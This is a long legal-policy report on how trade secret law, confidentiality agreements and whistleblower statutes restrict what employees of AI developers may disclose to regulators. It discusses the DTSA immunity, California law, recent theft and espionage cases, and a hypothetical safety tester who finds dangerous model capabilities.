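# Trade secrets and confidentiality as a reason to restrict what AI employees may disclose

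## What stops an AI employee from passing on what they know?

AI companies keep a lot of information from the public, and US law helps them do it. They can sue people under trade secret law for disclosing valuable secret information, and employees under contract law for breaking a promise of confidentiality. These restrictions matter for AI safety because employees may learn of a danger in a new system well before outsiders do, and a regulator may have no other way to hear of it. Whistleblower laws protect some employees who speak up, but many of those laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and an AI system can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. People therefore disagree about how far a company's real need for secrecy justifies limiting what its employees may tell the government.

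### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers business, scientific, technical and engineering information of every type, written down or not, so information rarely fails to qualify because of its subject matter. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. This last test referred to "the public" until 2016, when Congress replaced those words with a reference to people who can obtain economic value from the information, which in practice often means competitors.

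An employee cannot avoid trade secret law by leaving the documents at the office. Under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets if they meet the definition. Courts do not restrict a worker's general knowledge, skill and experience, even when she gained it on the job.

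Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, are the easiest case for an AI company. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, a lawyers' analysis, concludes that the weights of the most capable models, and the proprietary methods used to train them, "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. The trade-secret scholar Camilla Hrdy is more guarded in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), saying that weights "potentially" qualify. Some caution makes sense, since a company that publishes its weights, as Meta has with some of its Llama models, can hardly claim they are still secret. Sidney Wright, a law student, writes that trade secret law can also cover training data, model architecture, tuning methods and the knowledge of which approaches failed, all of which give an AI company its edge.

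Whether information counts as a trade secret depends on its level of detail as well as its topic. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) observes that companies find it easier to claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy a specific method but can do little with the knowledge that one exists. On that view, a particular technique for filtering training data may be a trade secret, while the fact that a developer filters its data probably isn't.

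The AI company xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, arguing that compliance would destroy its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court in California refused to block the law while the case went on. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too general and abstract. xAI has appealed, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and the ruling was only preliminary. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants trade secret protection has to identify the secret with some precision.

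It is less clear whether safety test results are trade secrets. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that a company's safety processes might be trade secrets, depending on how much advantage they confer, but that the results of those processes, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. The statutory test gives this some support, because a rival cannot build a better model just from learning that another company's model failed a safety test.

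But a process and its result can be hard to separate. A full test log might show which safeguards the developer tried, in what order, and why each failed, which comes close to the knowledge of failed approaches on Wright's list. A one-line finding and the log behind it could easily have different legal status. Companies already have to make such judgments. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, and the law firm ZwillGen expects legal teams to work out which test results they can safely withhold.

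Records of incidents and harm may not be the kind of information that trade secret law is meant to protect. Keeping them hidden can be worth a lot to a company, but mainly because customers and regulators would react badly to them, and much less because a competitor could use them. Graves and Katyal (2021) argue in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that companies are stretching trade secret law from a protection against unfair competition into a tool for "open-ended concealment". The legal site Jotwell's review of the article gives the example of the drug company Merck, which tried to shield data on the harms of its painkiller Vioxx. A court might not accept such a claim, but an employee who reports an incident should expect the company to make it.

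### What employees sign

A contract removes most of this uncertainty, to the employee's disadvantage. In a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), the employee promises not to share information that the employer treats as confidential, and the agreement defines which information that is. The information need not have economic value, and under some agreements it need not even be secret.

The best evidence on how far these contracts reach comes from *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024), for which Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 confidentiality agreements that had surfaced in federal trade secret lawsuits between May 2016 and May 2017. About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry, according to their ProMarket summary, *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024). About 88% barred the employee from using the information as well as disclosing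 it, and over 90% had no time limit. One staffing agency's agreement covered confidential information "of any kind, nature, or description" about its business, with no exceptions. These percentages may not hold for AI companies today, because the agreements are several years old, come from many industries and all surfaced in lawsuits. But agreements outside the sample probably also reach well past trade secrets, because employers in general have an incentive to write them broadly.

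That incentive is easy to see in litigation. An employer who sues a former employee typically brings both a trade secret claim and a contract claim. If the court finds no trade secret, the employer can still win on the contract. The NDA also strengthens the trade secret claim because it helps show that the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the employee had a duty not to disclose it. Trade secret law allows larger damages than contract law does, as well as claims against outsiders who never signed an agreement and possible criminal penalties.

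Courts generally enforce NDAs, but Hrdy and Seaman found a growing number of decisions, led by California, that strike down the broadest ones. Those decisions mostly concern workers who want to change jobs. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note that also deals mostly with such workers, favours narrower enforcement on the ground that other areas of law already largely protect the most valuable proprietary information. If that is right, NDAs could also be narrowed to allow warnings to regulators while leaving companies' most valuable information largely protected.

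A person who signs a nondisparagement agreement promises not to criticise the company, and the promise can cover opinions and publicly available facts. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI used until 2024, for example, a former employee could have broken this promise without revealing anything confidential. An engineer who publicly calls her former employer reckless, citing only the company's own published reports, may have breached a nondisparagement agreement even though she has disclosed no trade secret and probably breached no NDA.

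### Three fears and three shields

An employee who thinks of going to a regulator has at least three separate things to fear.

- **Dismissal.** The company may fire her, or demote her, or quietly stop giving her interesting work.
- **A trade secret case.** The company may sue her for misappropriation, and prosecutors may bring charges. Misappropriation includes disclosing a secret without the owner's consent when the person knew that she had learned it under a duty of secrecy. That definition contains no exception for a disclosure to the government, so any exception has to come from another provision.
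- **A contract case.** The company may sue her for breach of her NDA or nondisparagement agreement, whether or not she revealed a trade secret.

Each of these requires its own legal protection. Anti-retaliation protection forbids an employer from punishing a worker for a protected disclosure. Immunity removes liability for the disclosure itself, as the U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does for certain confidential reports of a suspected violation of law. A non-waiver clause prevents a contract from waiving the rights that a statute gives.

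Discussions of whistleblowing often treat retaliation bans, trade secret immunity and non-waiver clauses as one protection, but an employee who has one may still need the others. A ban on retaliation may get her job back but leave her open to a suit over the documents she handed in. Immunity from trade secret claims does not stop her employer from firing her. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that without a non-waiver clause, a company can weaken a whistleblower statute with a fairly standard NDA, even if it never meant to silence anyone. A court might refuse to enforce such an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but she cannot know that in advance. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee believed that going to the government would have breached the agreements they had signed. One answer is weak evidence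 of how common this belief is, but anyone who had read one of the broader agreements could reasonably share it.

### A dangerous model and a lawful release

Suppose an employee in California does safety testing for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. She sees results showing that a model gives strong help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Her managers have seen them too and intend to release the model anyway. The Institute for Law & AI uses an almost identical case to show where existing protection ends.

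No law forbids the release. This is consistent with SB 53, whose main duties are all to publish or report. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four: to publish a safety framework, to post a report before releasing a new model, to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and to report critical safety incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law sets no level of safety that a company's commitments must reach, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model and had reason to stress its gaps, but the list of duties supports it on this point. If the developer has filed everything it must and has told no lies, the employee has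 found a lawful danger, a serious risk to the public that arises without any breach of existing law.

Her report to a regulator could contain three kinds of material:

- **The test scores**, which show how much help the model gave. They have the weakest claim to be a trade secret, for the reasons that apply to safety findings generally.
- **The prompts that produced them**, meaning the exact questions and workarounds that drew the dangerous answers. These are doubtful. A tested set of prompts takes skill and time to assemble, and a rival's safety team could use it, so a developer could plausibly argue that it has economic value.
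- **A detail of the model's design** that explains why the safeguards fail. If the company has guarded it and competitors do not know it, this is very likely a trade secret.

A typical NDA would cover all three. If she has also signed a nondisparagement agreement, calling the release reckless could breach that too.

### The default position in US law

Legal protection for an employee who discloses what she knows depends on a mix of statutes and court-made rules. The Institute for Law & AI explains that, by default, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation. Congress has instead passed separate laws for workers in particular industries, including aviation, railways, food safety, nuclear power and mining. Some of these laws cover dangerous conditions that break no rule, but none is about AI. Other federal programmes cover particular types of wrongdoing. Encode's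 *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for technology workers, lists fraud against the government, false statements in public companies' filings and violations in commodities markets.

Securities law might protect employees who disclose safety concerns, because a company that misleads investors about its safety work may have committed fraud. But Wilson and colleagues point out that a developer that makes no safety promises has misled nobody, so employees at the least careful company would have the least protection.

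Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with a "public policy exception", a rule that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that offends public policy, but they report that courts have required the whistleblower to point to a specific statutory violation. The Institute for Law & AI is somewhat more hopeful and thinks that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety. Both agree that coverage varies from state to state, and an employee deciding whether to risk her career will learn how far the rule reaches only after she has been to court.

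California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has a general whistleblower statute that the Institute for Law & AI considers quite strong. *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee for giving information to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to prove her allegation, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. In the biological-weapon case, she has no such violation to report.

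The section's second limit is subdivision (g), which exempts an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. On its face, this means she could lose the statute's protection because of the design detail in her report, even if the release were illegal.

Some laws protect employees who disclose dangers that are not illegal. Illinois protects those who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and a similar standard protects federal government employees. SB 53 and other AI-specific measures of 2025 and 2026 have begun to extend this kind of protection to people who work on frontier models. Where those measures don't apply, section 1102.5 protects a safety tester in California only if she can identify a law that she reasonably believes her employer has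 broken.

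## Why do AI developers need secrecy?

The safety tester's employer has good reasons to keep some of what she knows inside the company. Research is expensive, and rivals could copy it cheaply. Rivals can also hire people to get at secrets, and foreign states can try to steal them. Some technical information would also be dangerous if the public had it. Recent cases suggest how strong each of these reasons is. But each is a reason to keep information from particular people, who usually don't include regulators.

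### Research that rivals could copy

A developer may have to run many expensive experiments to find a better way of training a model, and most of them fail. The useful result may fit on one page. A rival that obtains that page can skip the experiments and sell a similar model for less, because it doesn't have to recover their cost.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on experiments and discovers a method that brings in an extra $300 million before competitors work it out themselves. The developer gains $100 million. If an employee instead passes the method to a rival after three months and the extra income falls to $50 million, the developer loses $150 million. A developer that expected such a leak would not have run the experiments. The Institute for Law & AI gives this weaker incentive to do research as one reason not to protect every disclosure an employee might make.

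Patents would do little to protect training methods. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and a developer could rarely tell whether a rival was using a patented method in its data centres. A drug company, by contrast, can buy a competitor's pill and analyse it.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows that people do take this kind of information. Ding took material on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). It included chip blueprints, some of which were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities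 Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A judge later threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand.

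Developers have a real but limited interest in secrecy. Trade secret law does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, so secrecy only gives a developer a head start. In a field that moves this fast, many training methods probably lose most of their value within a few years. That makes it hard to justify the indefinite confidentiality agreements that Hrdy and Seaman found to be so common.

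It is also hard to say how much less research developers would do if they had somewhat less secrecy. Meta published the weights of some Llama models and still paid to develop new ones. This is only weak evidence that other developers would keep investing, because a company that chooses what to give away is better off than one that loses its best work without warning.

In the worked example, the developer lost money because a rival got the method. A regulator does not sell models, so if the tester sends a design detail to an agency and the agency keeps it confidential, the developer still has its head start.

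### Rivals who hire people for what they know

A developer can lose its secrets when employees who know them change jobs. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a whistleblower law protecting all disclosures about frontier models would let companies take weights and algorithmic secrets from competitors by poaching employees who have access to them. Under such a law, an engineer could take the files to her new employer and claim protection as a whistleblower.

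Confidentiality duties matter especially to AI developers in California because the state generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements, which are promises not to work for a competitor. A company therefore cannot stop a senior researcher from joining a rival and can only insist that she not take its secrets with her. If the law weakened that duty too, the company would have little protection left.

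In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code related to its Grok chatbot, when they left for jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026 and a revised version on June 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). The second dismissal was "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot file the same claims again. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

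Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* explains that xAI failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. Judge Lin did not find that everyone who left xAI did so without taking its secrets, and the ruling did not settle xAI's separate suit against Li, filed in August 2025, over his own conduct. The case suggests that a company can suspect poaching much more easily than it can tie a rival to a particular secret. Some real thefts will therefore go unpunished, which is a reason for employers to want strong rules, but some of the suspicions that employers cite will also be wrong.

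The history of California's technology industry also gives reason to doubt that poaching calls for very tight restrictions. The industry grew up in a state hostile to noncompetes, where engineers moved between competitors and took at least their general know-how with them. Companies kept investing in research anyway, so some leakage is evidently tolerable, although losing a complete set of model weights would be far worse than losing an engineer's general experience.

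The poaching argument works only against laws that protect disclosures regardless of who receives them. A law that protected only reports to regulators would not protect an engineer who gave her new employer a copy of her old employer's model weights.

### Theft by foreign states

A foreign government is a more dangerous thief than a business rival. It can spend more and wait longer, and a US court order will not deter it. A state that obtained a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying to train it, and could remove the developer's safeguards. Each extra person or agency with a copy of a secret also gives spies another target. This is the best argument for being careful even about disclosures to the US government, though how strong it is depends on how well agencies guard what they receive.

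The two best-known recent prosecutions support this fear less firmly than the headlines suggest. In Ding's case, prosecutors cited his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote of helping China to have internationally competitive computing power. On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The court had scheduled sentencing on the theft counts for September 1, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

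The US government still treats the matter as a threat from China. On October 19 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They are his own company, an investment firm that backs Chinese start-ups, and three entities connected to that firm. None is a government body. On the evidence so far, the Ding case is a better example of commercial copying than of state espionage.

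The second case is still open. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with government, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. To convict him of that offence, they do not have to prove that he took a trade secret or worked for a foreign state.

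Prosecutors have nevertheless stressed his links to Saudi Arabia. They told the court that agents arrested him "mere days" before he was due to leave for that country, and that a Saudi military official paid for the tickets his wife and son used to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers answered that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for a stay during his paternity leave (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*).

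In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was assuming, without support, that the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). On November 24 a magistrate judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, as The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports. The next day prosecutors moved to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as the hearing date. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial should begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

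Neither case has yet proved that a foreign state stole an AI secret. This is only weak evidence that states are not trying, since competent spies seldom end up in court and prosecutors find it hard to prove who a thief was working for. Some governments very likely want what frontier developers have.

But limits on what employees may tell a regulator don't necessarily do much to stop foreign spies. Someone willing to hide a recorder in a conference room won't worry about breaking an NDA, but a conscientious safety tester might worry a lot. An NDA can help a company or a prosecutor in court after a theft, but to prevent one, a company needs to control access to the information and notice when someone copies it. The judge in the Ding case called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still got 2,000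 pages out of Google, so better security would probably protect AI secrets more than stricter contracts would.

### Information that would be dangerous in itself

The first two interests belong mainly to the company, but the public also has a direct interest in keeping some information secret, because anyone who had it could do harm. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a whistleblower law could endanger people if it protected the public disclosure of details that helped bad actors reproduce a dangerous capability. In the biological-weapon case, if the tester posted the exact prompts that drew dangerous answers from the model, she would warn the public but also give instructions to anyone with access to the model.

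On December 5, 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws are mathematical, no single company can fix them with a software update. Users have to move to newer standards based on different mathematics, which takes time. Both companies had expected their own move to take several years and now aim to finish it in the first half of 2027. Publishing a working method before then could help attackers target systems that had not yet switched.

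The companies therefore withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries from the public, and restricted access to the findings. But they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

This is about as strong as a case for secrecy gets, but it only supports secrecy towards the public. The government needed to know because it could warn the operators of sensitive networks and press them to switch. Keeping the findings from officials would have left those networks exposed for longer. The discovery also did not depend on anyone having broken a law. If one of the companies had decided to tell nobody, an employee who took the findings to the same officials would have created no more danger than the companies did by reporting them.

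The episode is less informative about how companies behave when a finding makes them look bad. The companies had little reason to hide from officials that a model could find flaws in widely used cryptography. The discovery was alarming, but it also showed that the product was impressive, and the flaws were not the companies' fault. A developer would have much more reason to hide a failed safety test on a model due for release next week.

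Secrecy of this kind also has drawbacks, and it may not last. Outside experts cannot check a finding without seeing its details. Partial information can also cause alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the two companies coordinated their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding the method only delays them, which helps mainly if the people who have to fix the problem already know about it.

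### Secrets that serve none of these interests

Much of what a company wants to keep secret has no value to a rival or a spy. Suppose the tester has an email in which a manager overrules the safety team because a competitor is about to launch. Nobody could use that email to build a better model or a weapon. The company would still want to hide it because it is embarrassing, as Merck's data on Vioxx was.

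A company could reply that it needs confidentiality for honest discussion. If engineers expect officials to read every blunt message, they may stop writing them, and managers will then hear less about problems. This worry is serious and isn't covered by the four interests, but it is a stronger objection to press leaks than to confidential reports to a regulator. It is also weaker when managers have already heard the blunt message and decided to ignore it. Engineers may also stop writing such messages if they learn that nobody acts on them.

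Security failures are a more awkward example, because keeping quiet about them can expose the secrets that silence is meant to protect. After OpenAI disclosed the recording device, several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. They thought the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology.

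One of their complaints was about how OpenAI stored its code. Most of it sat in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain its model weights. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One of the sources said that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security infrastructure. Because the sources are anonymous and former employees can have grievances, the report does not establish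 how weak the controls were, but it is decent evidence that staff saw a problem and spent years trying to get it fixed internally.

A company with poor security has reasons for silence that have little to do with protecting its technology. Admitting the problem could frighten investors, and it could weaken the company's trade secret claims by casting doubt on whether its protective measures were reasonable. If a confidentiality rule stops an employee from telling a regulator that model weights are easy to steal, the rule may do more to help foreign thieves than to stop them.

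She would still need to be careful about whom she told, because a description of a security hole is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it. That is a good reason to keep such a report out of the newspapers until the company has fixed the problem, but not to keep it from an agency that could press the company to fix it.

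## What does the federal trade-secret immunity protect?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets, also gives immunity from trade secret claims to people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). This immunity would not protect the safety tester in the biological-weapon case, because the release she wants to report breaks no law. Even if an employee does have a violation to report, her employer may sue her for breach of contract instead, and the immunity rule does not mention contracts.

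### The problem Congress set out to solve

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime, with an exception for whistleblowers. Under the original version of the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, the act did not prohibit anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government body with lawful authority over it.

The 1996 act's exception did little for a whistleblower whose own employer was suing her. The act gave companies no right to sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the later bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). Companies sued under state law instead, where the federal exception did not apply.

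Courts recognised a limited privilege to disclose a trade secret in the public interest, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), Berkeley law professor Peter Menell's summary of his article "Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection". Whether the privilege applied depended on the nature of the information, how the person had obtained it and why they disclosed it. Employees could not predict the outcome, and most did not know that the privilege existed. Menell also wrote that a growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers, and even their lawyers, for violating NDAs. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, likewise told the Senate committee that whistleblowers faced threats of counterclaims, according to Whistleblower Network News' *“Defend Trade Secrets Act” Signed into Law* (2016).

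Menell was thinking mainly of financial fraud, such as the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom and Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. He believed that regulators could have prevented them if they had known what was happening inside the firms. He proposed letting employees take trade secrets to "trusted intermediaries", meaning government officials and lawyers, who already have duties to keep such information confidential. The government would get its evidence without competitors seeing the secret, so the company would keep its advantage. He also wanted NDAs to include a notice to employees about this option.

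Congress was already considering a bill to let companies sue in federal court. On January 28, 2016, sixteen days after Menell's post, Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley offered an amendment that closely followed his plan, and the committee accepted it by voice vote. Grassley said the amendment would ensure that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft" for responsibly exposing misconduct. President Obama signed the bill on May 11.

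The amendment replaced the 1996 exception and changed most of its terms:

| | 1996 exception | 2016 immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Liability removed | Liability under the 1996 act | Criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law |
| Who may receive the secret | A government body with authority over the violation | Any federal, state or local official, or an attorney |
| Purpose | Reporting a suspected violation of law | Solely reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law |
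| Confidentiality | Not required | Required |

The new rule is broader in most respects, but Congress kept the requirement of a suspected violation. The committee's explanation of the amendment does not discuss dangers that are legal. The drafters were worried about fraud, which is illegal by definition, so they probably had little reason to consider such dangers.

A week before the House passed the bill, Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016) objected that the immunity apparently would not cover someone who disclosed a secret to show that the law itself was wrong. Its example was the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore finance documents that revealed scandalous conduct, much of it legal. An AI employee who reports a lawful danger is in the same position, since part of her complaint is that the law should forbid what her employer is doing.

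### Who can tell whom, and why

The immunity covers any "individual", including contractors and consultants as well as employees, but probably not organisations. If an outside firm tests a developer's models and reports what it finds, the immunity would cover the staff member who makes the disclosure but might not cover the firm.

An employee can disclose the secret to a federal, state or local official, "either directly or indirectly", or to an attorney. The official no longer needs authority over the violation, so she does not lose her protection by picking the wrong agency. This helps because it is often unclear which agency is responsible for AI. The rule does not cover disclosures to foreign governments, journalists or independent researchers. For example, an employee could not rely on it if she sent a trade secret to the EU's AI Office or Britain's AI Security Institute.

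The disclosure must be made "in confidence", a phrase the statute does not define. A private message to an official would presumably qualify, but a comment on a public website would not.

An employee's purpose in disclosing a trade secret must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She does not have to prove the violation. Unlike California's section 1102.5, the U.S. Code does not require her suspicion to be reasonable, although a court might be reluctant to protect a suspicion that had no basis. The law she suspects was violated does not have to concern safety or fraud, and a court has applied the immunity in a case about employment discrimination.

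The statute separately protects a person who discloses a trade secret in a document she files in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if she files it under seal so that the public cannot read it. This protection does not mention a suspected violation, but someone who files a lawsuit normally has to allege that the defendant broke a law or violated a legal right, and the tester would struggle to do so. A "proceeding" might include an agency proceeding, but the Senate committee described the provision as covering judicial proceedings.

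Another provision lets an employee who sues her employer for retaliation give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, if she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order. Without this, a company could fire her over a report and then use trade secret law to keep the report out of her lawsuit. But the provision covers only retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law, so it has the same gap as the main rule.

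### The notice employers must give

Mondaq's *The Whistleblower Protections of the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a lawyers' commentary, argues that the immunity could have a broad effect only if employees learn about it. The Act requires employers to describe the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. Employers can also comply by having the contract refer to a separate document that sets out their policy on reporting suspected violations. The duty covers contracts signed or updated after May 11, 2016.

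The penalty for leaving out the notice is mild. Suppose a company proves that an employee wilfully and maliciously misappropriated a secret, causing a loss of $1 million. A federal court could award the company $1 million for the loss, up to $2 million in exemplary damages to punish the employee, and legal fees. If the company never gave her the notice, it loses the exemplary damages and fees under the DTSA, but it can still recover the $1 million and ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids her from disclosing or using the secret. The penalty does not expressly cover exemplary damages or fees under state trade secret law.

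A company that never sues its employees loses nothing by leaving out the notice, and it might gain if employees who do not know about the immunity stay quiet. An employee who never received the notice still has the immunity, but that does not help her if she decides not to report because she thinks she has none.

An accurate notice could also discourage the safety tester, because she would read that the law protects reports of suspected violations and could reasonably conclude that it does not cover her report.

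### Can the immunity end a lawsuit early?

The immunity protects employees much better if it can end a lawsuit at the beginning. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case before either side has to hand over evidence. At that stage, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the company's complaint are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim. If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the employee may face demands for documents, questioning under oath and a trial. Even if she wins after two years, she could have spent her savings on lawyers, and other companies might not want to hire someone whom a former employer had accused of theft.

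The first reported decision on the immunity, *Unum Group v. Loftus*, went against the employee. Timothy Loftus was a director of disability insurance benefits at Unum, an insurer. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims handling. Cameras then recorded him carrying boxes and a shopping bag full of documents out of the office, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016). He returned his laptop but kept the documents. His lawyer told Unum that they might be relevant to government inquiries into its business and that Loftus had handed them over to get legal advice.

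Unum sued, and Loftus asked the court to dismiss the trade secret claims, arguing that he was immune. In December 2016 the judge refused. He treated the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and show applies. The complaint did not establish which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to return the documents and destroy any copies. The two sides agreed to end the case in February 2017, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, so the court never finally decided whether Loftus was immune.

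In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Menell criticized the ruling. He compared immunity to a vaccine, which is supposed to prevent a disease rather than treat it. If a company can keep a case going just by questioning the employee's motives, he argued, the threat of a lawsuit will silence people almost as well as it did before 2016. He also objected to the judge's order, which barred Loftus from giving the documents to any third party, presumably including the government, without the court's permission, and made him state under oath whether he had already done so. A company could use such an order to discover a secret government investigation.

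Menell knew better than most people what the immunity was for, since Congress had largely adopted his idea. But the judge's caution is understandable, because Unum did not know what Loftus had taken and believed the papers might include customers' health insurance information. If an employee's word were enough to end a case, an engineer leaving for a rival could copy her employer's files, give one set to a lawyer and claim to be a whistleblower before anyone checked whether she had kept another. The statute's wording does not settle the matter either. Congress called the rule an immunity, but the statute says a whistleblower shall not be "held" liable, which protects her more clearly from losing a lawsuit than from having to defend one.

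Menell's test would deal with much of this problem. The employee would swear that she had disclosed the secret only to officials or a lawyer, in confidence, and only to report or investigate a suspected violation. The company could then continue its lawsuit only if it produced concrete evidence that she had done something else. A thief could lie in her sworn statement, but she would be committing perjury. But the statute does not set out this procedure, so judges have relied on the ordinary rules for dismissing cases.

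Under those rules, results have depended heavily on which facts the judge could consider. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), Wendy Christian had sued the drug company Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after it fired her. During the case she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which she had given to her lawyers. Lannett responded with a trade secret claim under the DTSA. The judge dismissed it because of the immunity, apparently the first time a court had done so, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018).

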